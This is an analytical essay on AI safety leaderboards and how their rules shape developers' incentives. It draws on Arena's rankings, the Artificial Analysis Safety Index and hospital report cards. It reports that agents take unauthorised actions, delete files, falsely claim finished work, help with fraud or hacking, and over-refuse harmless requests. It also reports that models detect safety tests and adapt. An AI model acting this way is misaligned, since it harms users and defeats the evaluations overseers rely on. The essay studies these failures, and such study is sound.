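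The index deliberately covers only a few harms that almost everyone condemns, in the areas of hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. The company plans to add sycophancy, deception and malicious use of tools by agents in later versions, so for now a model that flatters users into bad decisions could still rank first.

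*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much a safety score can depend on which harms are tested. The 20 models averaged 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. These models are now old, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a high score on one kind of harm as a sign of general safety. The Safety Index leaves privacy, where the models did worst, for later.

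Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, where filters may block a request before the model answers. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without filters. Testing them this way fairly represents what a determined wrongdoer would face, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter will have a safer system than the score suggests, and a developer of open-weight models can't raise its score by offering a better filter.

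The company developed its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and more than 20 other organisations supported the work, including several that make AI models. This industry involvement makes the companies being ranked more likely to take the ranking seriously. It also gives some of them a say in what counts as unsafe, although the list includes child safety and nuclear weapons, which would be hard to call lenient choices.

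Artificial Analysis plots the Safety Index against its Intelligence Index but keeps the two scores separate. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index is a refusal test, so a model that became more willing to help with weapons would keep its place in the ranking that gets most of the attention.

### Formulas that reward balance

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, tried to put safety and capability into one ranking. They run the LibrAI leaderboard, which in its first version covered 26 models from 14 organisations and drew its safety tests from 57 datasets. They rejected the plain average because it rewards a developer that improves one quality and ignores the other just as much as one that improves both. Instead, they measure how far a model is from a perfect score on both. With safety x and capability y on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is:

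1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

Because the formula squares each shortfall, one large shortfall lowers the score more than two medium ones with the same total. A model with 90 for safety and 70 for capability has the same plain average as one with 80 for each, but the formula gives the first 77.6 and the second 80. Li and colleagues contrast this with the root mean square, another common average, which would put the first model slightly ahead at 80.6.

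However, a formula that rewards balance can also reward a loss of safety. Under this formula, the benefit of a small improvement in either score is proportional to that score's shortfall from 100. A model with 95 for safety and 60 for capability gains eight times as much from an extra point of capability as from an extra point of safety. If its developer raised capability to 63 and let safety fall to 90, the overall score would rise from 71.5 to 72.9, even though the safety shortfall had doubled. A plain average would fall by a point. The formula protects safety well in capable but unsafe models, which were Li and colleagues' concern, but it encourages developers of safe, less capable models to trade safety for capability.

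They also built a voting site where users compare two anonymous answers and say separately which is more helpful and which is safer. This addresses a weakness of Arena's battles, where users have to express both opinions in a single vote. On the new site, a user could rate a refusal as safer and the other answer as more helpful. The site was too new to contribute to the first ranking, so there is no evidence yet on how people use the safety question.

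OR-Bench, one of the tests in the Safety Index, focuses on over-refusal. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* entry, 26 older models answer 150 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and 150 toxic ones. A model's score is the share of all 300 prompts it handles correctly. A version of GPT-4 came first with 92%, while Llama 2 70B and Claude 2.1 tied for last with 50%.

A model that refused every prompt would also score 50%, as would one that answered every prompt. Readers can't tell a useless model from a dangerous one by this single figure, so any ranking of this kind should print the two rates separately. The software recognises refusals by their stock phrases, so it can miss a polite refusal in unusual words.

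### What agents do without permission

The tests so far measure what a model writes, but an agent can also do damage while carrying out an innocent request. Arena launched its Alignment Index for such cases on October 8, 2026. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index counts three kinds of failure: unauthorised actions, false attribution (crediting something to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (an agent claiming to have finished work it hasn't done).

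Arena took the evidence from over 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own work. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Real sessions have an advantage over invented tests because they contain tasks people actually set and give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

Rankings like Arena's index can compare models much better on common failures than on the rare disasters that people fear most. The 27 models averaged about 3,300 sessions each. If agents delete files without permission once in 1,000 sessions, each model would have about three cases on average, and two equally careful agents could easily show one case and five. A failure that happens once in 100 sessions would produce about 33 cases, enough to distinguish a careful agent from one that is twice as careless.

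A model can score well on alignment and also rank high on ability. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for November 22 ranks 69 agents on programming work. Claude Opus 5.5 came second at its highest setting, and GPT-6.1 Sol came 13th. This is some evidence against a fixed trade-off between alignment and ability, though Anthropic and OpenAI may be good at both.

The Coding Index combines whether the agent finished the task, whether users praised it or complained, how well it followed corrections, and how reliably it used the command line. It leaves out alignment, which has its own page. Users who notice that an agent has deleted their files will presumably complain, which lowers its coding score. But they may praise an agent that falsely claims to have run a check if nobody verifies the claim.

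### Agents that agree to do harm

Arena published a separate safety ranking for agents on December 3. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes how it works. Arena went through 180,000 real conversations and selected 735 requests that a model should refuse, all involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy. Each of 15 open-weight models then tried each request five times in an environment without internet access, and other AI models judged whether the model had helped.

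The agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, was the safest at 3.6%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the most compliant at 44.2%. The agents helped with fraud more often than with hacking (18.9% versus 11.6%).

For someone worried about determined attackers, the success rate over five attempts is a better basis for ranking models than the rate for one, because an attacker who fails once can ask again. Across all the models, the five-attempt rate was 28.8%, nearly double the rate for one. MiniMax's model complied at least once in five attempts on 68.3% of the requests. If each attempt had an independent 44.2% chance of success, the figure would have been about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests quite consistently and comply with others almost every time.

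Models that used a tool straight away went on to comply in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% of those that first replied in words. A model that is about to refuse will naturally start with words, so writing first may not be what causes the refusal. Training a model to open with a sentence of reflection might therefore change these percentages without changing how often it complies overall.

In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had already used a tool. A chatbot that begins a harmful reply and then stops has usually done little harm, but an agent may have already sent a fraudulent message by the time it refuses. A ranking based only on the final reply would count that case as safe.

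All 735 requests are harmful, so this ranking follows the rule under which C won, and an agent that never did anything would come first. This matters less while Arena separately ranks the same agents for useful work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, had the second-lowest compliance rate, 8.4%, and came 24th of 69 in the Coding Index, so its refusals don't come from an inability to do anything. Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test commercial models next, so it doesn't yet cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

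### Grades for companies

A model's safety depends partly on company decisions, such as how much testing to do before a release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade companies instead of models. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. In December 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Anthropic first with 2.67 points and OpenAI second with 2.31, both a C+. Google DeepMind got a C with 2.08 points. The other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) got a D or D−, with scores from 1.17 down to 0.98, so close that their order means little.

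The grades rest on 35 indicators in six areas, and ten of them concern what a company discloses. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing more about its work, without changing any of its models. That may still be worth rewarding, since outsiders can't judge what a company keeps secret. The grades don't measure usefulness, so a company can't make up for weak safety with a popular product.

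The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is from July. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic came first again, leading in five of the six areas. The panel also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". An overall grade can hide a serious objection in one area behind good marks in others, which is also why B wins under the plain average.

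### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these rankings rely on AI models as judges, because no one could pay people to read tens of thousands of answers. Judges don't have to be wrong often to spoil a safety ranking. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and the judge gets 3% of verdicts wrong in both directions. The model's measured refusal rate is:

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 95.1%

The model only just passes a 95% safety floor, and about 60% of its recorded failures are the judge's mistakes. This share grows as models improve, so differences between the safest models may mostly reflect which answers confused the judge.

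AI judges can also be biased toward their own answers, which Arena found in September 2026 they chose 70% more often than people did. The study compared ordinary preferences, and a judge might be less biased when deciding whether an answer helps someone make a weapon. Still, a safety ranking whose only judge is one company's model should not rank that company's models unless someone checks a sample of the verdicts by hand.

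### Models that recognise or train for the test

OpenAI says that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a summary of The Decoder's reporting in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it detects a test and 90% when it doesn't, and it detects 60% of the tests. It would score 95.4% and meet the minimum safety score, even though it complies with one harmful request in ten in ordinary use.

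Invented prompts make this easier. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an industry safety test, lists artificial prompts and the lack of long conversations among its limitations. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tries to do better by testing 37 kinds of behaviour in conversations that put a model under pressure over several turns. Arena's safety ranking uses requests from real people, but an agent may still notice that its environment is cut off from the internet.

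Developers can also train for the test directly, which now takes little time or hardware. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol one graphics processor, 12 hours and 338 questions from two public safety tests, including XSTest. It wrote its own examples of good behaviour, trained Gemma on them, checked the score and tried again.

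Skye and Eam withheld another 337 questions until GPT had chosen its final version. This catches a model that has only memorised the practice questions, but not one that has learned to handle only the kinds of request in these two tests, because the withheld questions came from the same tests.

Old public tests also stop being informative. Stanford AIMS Lab marks XSTest as saturated after results from 81 models, meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models. The high scores could reflect real progress, training on the questions, or both. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the security firm keeps its questions secret to prevent such training, but this also keeps outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. The LibrAI leaderboard draws a new sample of questions every quarter and publishes the old one, so people can inspect the questions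 once they no longer count toward the ranking.

### Whether buyers look at a separate list

A separate safety ranking can work only if somebody acts on it. In the earlier model of a developer with two kinds of work, safety effort halved from 0.67 to 0.33 when the reward for rank rose from 1 to 1.5. A safety ranking would increase the reward for safety work, and raising that reward from 1 to 1.25 would bring safety effort back to 0.67. In this example, the safety ranking would need to matter only a sixth as much as the main ranking.

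Nobody seems to have measured whether safety grades affect what buyers choose. Enterprise DNA, which sells AI services to businesses, advises buyers to consider the Future of Life Institute's grades, but that doesn't show that they do. Heart patients in New York hardly moved towards the better-rated surgeons, even though they were choosing who would operate on them.

Arena's Alignment Index will probably affect sales sooner than the Safety Index because it counts failures that hurt the customer, such as deleted files and claims of checks that were never run. The Safety Index is mostly about harm to other people. Large companies may still care about it because they fear a scandal, and regulators could take an interest too.

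Even if buyers ignore a safety ranking, developers might respond to a low place out of pride or embarrassment, as Pennsylvania's surgeons seem to have done to their report cards. But in 2024 developers could often avoid being compared. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a finding that researchers had published 102 safety tests since 2018 but only 12 had been used on leading models, and developers reported results on a narrow selection of their own. When an outside organisation runs the same tests on every major model, a developer can no longer leave out the tests it does badly on.

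### Whether any developer has responded

No developer appears to have said publicly that it changed a model because of a safety ranking. The most relevant rankings are too new to have had much effect. By early December 2026, Arena's Alignment Index was two months old, and the Safety Index and Arena's agent safety ranking had existed for less than a week.

Arena reports that alignment improved from one generation of models to the next, but those models came out before the index did, so the index can't have caused the improvement. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model went beyond its tasks, ten days before Arena began ranking agents on that behavior. Developers evidently had reasons other than these rankings to work on alignment.

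The Future of Life Institute's grades have been around for longer, and the signs are discouraging. Krishan reports that the July edition found companies reversing their bans on military use and retreating from their own red lines. Experts were publicly grading them at the time. The grades may have prevented something worse, but there is no comparison group of ungraded companies to show it.

The Safety Index may soon offer a better test of whether developers respond to a safety ranking, because Artificial Analysis has announced which harms the index scores now and which it will add later. Researchers could compare how often models released before and after December 2026 refuse requests in each group. If developers respond to the ranking, refusals of requests for help with hacking, which the index already scores, should improve more than refusals of requests for sexual images of people who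 haven't consented, which it doesn't yet cover. General progress in safety training should improve both. The comparison would understate the ranking's effect if developers prepared early for the harms due to be added. Researchers would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, since a developer could raise its refusal rate for hacking by refusing every question about computer security.

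## Rules on testing, version checks and publication

A leaderboard's operator also decides how often developers may test a model before release, which prompts count, and how to present results. These rules affect what a developer can gain from a permissive or flattering model, even if the voters and the scoring formula stay the same.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

When a developer tests several equally good versions and publishes only the luckiest score, the size of the error follows a simple formula. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the published score will on average be too high by:

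c × σ

The number c depends only on how many versions the developer tests. It is 0 for one version, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more noisy scores is too high on average.

Luck affects scores less as votes accumulate. Arena's margins of error in September imply that a score's standard error, σ, is about 290 divided by the square root of the number of votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, σ is 9.2 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

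Votes cast after the developer has made its choice are accurate on average. If Arena keeps n votes from the private test and adds m fresh ones, the inflation falls to:

c × σ × n / (n + m)

The table assumes 1,000 test votes for each version:

| Versions tested | Points too high at launch | After 1,000 fresh votes | After 9,000 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
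| 10 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 27 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 1.8 |

The two identical models that Cohere submitted fit this pattern. Their scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way, so the higher of the two scores should be about 6 points too high on average. It was 8.5 points above the pair's average.

A temporarily inflated score can still help a developer. Suppose its models are truly 5 points weaker than a rival's, but it tests ten versions and the rival tests one. It would launch about 9 points ahead and fall behind only after roughly 1,800 new votes, by which time articles about its first place might already be published.

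Arena could remove this luck immediately by discarding the test votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, without giving a reason. But fresh votes correct only for luck, so a version that won its private test by refusing fewer requests would keep that advantage.

### Five proposed reforms

Singh and colleagues proposed five changes to Arena's rules. The table compares them with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

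| Proposal | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | Only the developer receives private scores, and it may withdraw a version during the test |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time per developer | Developers may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No shares. Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse and dearer than others |
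| Choose battles that settle the most uncertain scores | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |
| List every removed model publicly | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has therefore accepted only the last proposal in full. The list began in June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that Arena had effectively stopped showing to users, although its code listed only 47 as retired.

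The ban on retraction would let readers see that a score was the best of 27 and discount it. It would not stop a developer from releasing whichever version voters liked best, and readers could not tell from the scores alone whether that version refused fewer requests. Arena already applies a similar rule to public models. Once testing begins, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

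A cap would do more for safety because it limits how many versions a developer can choose from. In the earlier example, the best-ranked of 27 versions refused about 2.5% of prompts, compared with an average of 3%. With only three versions, the winner would refuse about 2.8%. However, a developer could still test 27 versions in nine rounds of three unless the cap also covered the total. It could also choose among versions using its own paid testers, whom Arena's rules don't cover.

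Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping models anonymous before release. In 2025 Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" label it introduced that September applies to any model that a developer first tested anonymously, but only until the model has "enough" fresh votes. More models now carry the warning, but readers no longer know when it should end. If a model had received 1,000 votes in testing, a third of its score inflation would have remained at the old threshold, or nearly 5 points if the developer had tested ten versions.

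The proposals on removal and sampling are mostly about fairness between developers. Removing a model can distort the scores of others because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that battles take place under constant conditions, while Arena's prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D was removed before the second kind became common, B kept its early wins against D but avoided the later losses, which changed the final ranking.

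Some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles in early 2025, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka's models. Arena says it reweights battles so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores, but reweighting doesn't even out the number of prompts developers collect. An April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave extra sampling of new or leading models as an example of an adjustment. The current text still permits adjustments but no longer gives the example.

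Fairer sampling would reduce the advantage of large companies, but developers would still have the same incentive to please voters. It might even spread that incentive to small developers that now have little hope of reaching the top.

### Whether customers get the ranked model

After the dispute over the customised version of Llama 4 Maverick, the obvious remedy was to require that the ranked model be the one people can use. Arena now lists only models that are generally available to the public worldwide, except that a developer may offer a model on Arena up to two weeks before its wider release if it confirms in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

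The written confirmation applies only to this early-release route. When a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena relies instead on the preliminary label and fresh votes. The fresh votes should eventually correct the score, provided they are for the released version.

The same model can behave differently under different standing instructions, known as a system prompt. A prompt such as "be warm and avoid lecturing the user" could change a model's tone and perhaps which requests it refuses. The April policy said developers could choose a system prompt for public models on Arena, but the current policy omits that sentence. A strict version check would cover the prompt as well as the model, and would compare answers instead of relying on what the developer says.

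The rule also requires developers to keep a ranked model available for only 30 days. They can update the product later, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o more flattering. Arena could detect such changes by sending the same prompts to the product every month.

A version check protects buyers from a misleading score, but it could make the models they use either safer or less safe. Meta's customers did not get the crowd-pleasing version of Maverick. Under a strict check, a developer that wants the higher score has to sell the crowd-pleasing version to everyone. It then faces complaints and lawsuits if that version causes harm, which should make it more careful about harming customers but does less to deter it from harming other people.

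### New York's exclusion of patients in shock

An operator can also change which cases count. In 2006, New York began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock from its published death rates for angioplasty, first as a trial and then permanently from 2008. Officials were responding to concern that doctors were avoiding these patients to protect their figures.

Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) describes a study by McCabe and colleagues of 45,977 patients who had a heart attack with shock between 2002 and 2012. About a quarter were in New York. The others were in California, Michigan, New Jersey and Massachusetts, the last of which also published death rates. The researchers compared how treatment and survival changed after 2006, adjusting for differences between patients:

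| Change after 2006 | New York | Other four states |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of angioplasty | +28% | +9% |
| Chance of dying in hospital | −24% | −9% |

Both differences are too large to be due to chance. If the other states show what would have happened in New York without the exclusion, then the exclusion gave more patients access to angioplasty and may have saved lives.

However, Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, found no such advantage. They matched 2,126 similar patients in New York and Michigan, taken from a national sample of hospital stays:

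| Patients in shock who had angioplasty | New York | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005, before the exclusion | 31.1% | 41.2% |
| 2006–2007, trial exclusion | 39.8% | 52.6% |
| 2008–2011, permanent exclusion | 40.7% | 57.8% |

Treatment became more common in New York, but it grew at least as fast in Michigan, which had not changed any such rule. The gap between the states widened from 10 to 17 percentage points, but the sample is small, so the faster growth in Michigan could be chance.

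The two studies found nearly the same change in New York, where the matched patients' chance of angioplasty rose by 31%. Their results differ for the comparison states, with a rise of 40% in Michigan but only 9% in McCabe's four states. Bangalore and colleagues got similar results when they compared New York with New Jersey or California, so the choice of Michigan alone doesn't explain the conflict. McCabe's estimates are more precise because the study had far more patients, but we can't tell from a large sample whether New York would otherwise have followed the other states.

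The fall in deaths also seems too large for the additional angioplasties alone to explain. If 40% of New York's patients in shock had died in hospital before the change, the extra fall compared with the other states would be about 6 deaths per hundred patients. If 31% had received angioplasty before the change, the extra rise in procedures would also be about 6 per hundred. Nearly every additional angioplasty would then have had to save a life to account for the fall. Other improvements in care probably contributed, and hospitals may have begun to record milder cases as shock once those patients no longer counted.

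New York also had more room to improve, because it began the study period with significantly worse death rates for these patients than the other states, according to Cardiovascular Business. The exclusion probably helped some patients get treatment, but the evidence that it improved survival is weaker than it appears from McCabe's figures.

More recent records give little reason to think that many treatable patients still go without invasive treatment. In *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025) examined patients with a severe type of heart attack and shock at 11 New York hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors treated 87% of them invasively. When doctors did not, the most common recorded reasons were uncertainty about brain damage (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other illnesses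 (25%).

Adi and colleagues conclude that fear of bad results still seems to play a role. That is possible, since few doctors would record such a motive in a patient's notes, but the recorded reasons are all respectable and the study had no comparison state. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017) report in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* that in 2010 the state had already excluded some patients with cardiac arrest and coma as well.

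If the state excludes patients in shock from its published death rates, a hospital that treats them badly no longer looks worse for it. The state could avoid this by publishing a separate death rate for everyone admitted in shock, treated or not.

### Leaving harmful prompts out of the vote

Arena could exclude clearly harmful prompts from its vote-based score, as New York excluded patients in shock. If a battle began with a request for help growing anthrax, for example, trained judges would assess the answers separately. A model would then regain the points it lost by refusing dangerous requests but not those it lost through over-refusal, as it would with a style correction limited to harmful prompts.

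Arena already filters votes for other reasons. In September 2025 it began using a language model to remove requests for pictures that the models on its vision leaderboard could not produce. It also removes votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns.

Harmful prompts are harder to identify. Suppose 0.5% of prompts are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them but also removes 2% of harmless prompts. About four fifths of the prompts it removes would be harmless, because harmful prompts are so rare.

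Those mistakes would tend to fall on the same harmless prompts that an overcautious model refuses. A question about killing a frozen process, for example, looks dangerous to both the model and a crude filter for the same reason. The model in the earlier example refused harmless requests in 2.5% of all battles. If the filter's mistakes all fell on these battles, it would remove about four fifths of them, and the penalty for over-refusal would drop from 7 points to 1.4. Judges should therefore check the removed prompts for both failings and mark a model down for refusing a harmless one.

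This rule removes the reward for dangerous help, but only the separate safety score rewards refusing. The rule does nothing about flattery and false confidence, because they occur in answers to ordinary prompts, which would still count in the vote.

### Ranks, grades and private reports

A numbered ranking gives models different places even when their scores barely differ. Arena publishes margins of error and marks the ties they imply, so careful readers can see that many of these places mean nothing, but a model can still make headlines as the new leader.

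Broad grades weaken the reward for small gains. If Arena put models into bands 50 points wide and scores were spread evenly, an 8-point gain would change the grade of about one model in six. A developer in the middle of a band could make its model more cautious and lose a few points without dropping a grade. But a developer just below a boundary would have more reason to seek extra votes than it does now, because moving up a grade would be worth more than moving up a place.

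The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, an American professional body, gives heart surgery programmes one star if their results are statistically worse than average, two if they are statistically indistinguishable from average and three if they are statistically better. Most programmes get two. This avoids ranking hospitals by luck, but patients learn little about the large middle group.

MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent, mainly by comparing their rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models. A chatbot earns Excellent only if it answers fewer than 0.1% of prompts unsafely. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand could therefore deny that grade to a model that gave no unsafe answers.

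The operator could also send results only to the developers it assesses. Kolstad's results for surgeons support this idea, but the results for English ambulance services count against it. Private reports would remove the publicity that rewards a pleasing manner. But developers could still use confidential feedback from voters to choose the most popular version of a model, so private reporting suits safety tests better than Arena's votes.

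### Reports on hospitals or surgeons

New York named hospitals in December 1990 and surgeons a year later. Naming surgeons greatly increased the role of luck. A surgeon who performs 100 operations with a 2% risk of death expects two deaths and has about a 14% chance of four or more, which would at least double the rate. For a hospital with 500 such operations, the chance of the rate at least doubling is about one in 300. A single risky patient can therefore hurt a surgeon's rate more than a hospital's.

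Naming surgeons also gave patients information they couldn't get from hospital averages, and Mukamel and colleagues found that patients made some use of it. That supports reporting on individual surgeons, but the study measured patients' choices, not whether surgeons turned more people away. The effects of hospital and surgeon reports on access are also hard to separate because the two began so close together.

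Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that reviews of public reporting find mostly positive effects on patients' outcomes, although the studies vary widely. They say that publishing individual angioplasty doctors' results is especially contentious, because of doubts about risk adjustment and fears that doctors will avoid risky cases. Reporting results by hospital reduces this avoidance but makes a weak doctor harder to identify among good colleagues.

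The AI counterpart of a hospital report would be an average score across all the models a developer sells. If a company had five models and inflated one score by 14 points, its average would rise by less than 3. The company would gain less from tuning a single model for voters, but buyers would learn less about the model they meant to use. The average could also conceal one dangerous model among four safe ones, so any minimum safety standard should still apply to each model.

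### Outside audits

Ranking rules are hard to enforce when developers hold most of the evidence. An auditor with access to a company's records could check how many versions it tested, how often each one refused dangerous requests, and whether the released model matched the tested one. The misreported waiting lists in England show the need for such checks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted outside audits in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the companies are to hire auditors by December 31, while minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Some auditors may therefore start before anyone has settled what they should check.

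Audits would discourage false statements about versions and tests. But a developer that openly trained its model to please voters would still pass an audit, unless the standards also covered how it chose between versions. And if a company hires and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

### Who pays for Arena

Arena has a similar conflict of interest. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, as it announced in *New Product* under its earlier name, LMArena. Customers get detailed results, samples of users' feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Nine months later, the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena raised another $200 million in October 2026 in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *Arena*, a profile by the financial data company Preqin.

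In its announcement, Arena promised to evaluate all models by the same method with no preferential treatment, keep the public leaderboard free, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and open-weight developers. It has also published the code that calculates the scores. The strongest point in its favour is that it has a commercial incentive to be impartial. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, argues that Arena's business works only if buyers believe that nobody can buy a place on the leaderboard. A developer would gain little from paying a discredited ranker for an evaluation.

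This gives Arena a good reason not to tamper with scores, and none of the critics' evidence shows that it has. The critics, including Singh and colleagues, mostly object to the rules. Willison had suspected for some time that the best models weren't ranked highest, partly because his favourite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only 20th. One user's taste is weak evidence against millions of votes, but his concern about private previews is consistent with the study.

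Published code doesn't show how many private tests each developer ran, so it can't settle a dispute about the rules. The data might settle it, but Arena has become vaguer about what it releases. In 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard. Its current policy refers only to "a fraction of the data collected from the platform", which may or may not include all those votes.

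One proposed reform, a strict cap on private versions, would make it harder to select for permissive answers. It is especially unattractive to Arena because it would reduce the company's revenue. Sacra reports that this revenue grows with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts that customers use. If each version needed the same number of votes, a developer that tested 27 versions would bring in about nine times as much as one that tested three.

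Arena set its lenient rule on private versions before it sold evaluations, so revenue can't be why the rule began, though it could be why the rule survives. A flat annual fee would remove the reason to encourage more tests, and a public count of each customer's private versions would let outsiders check for favours. Arena would still depend on a few large developers, any of which could stop paying if it disliked a new rule.
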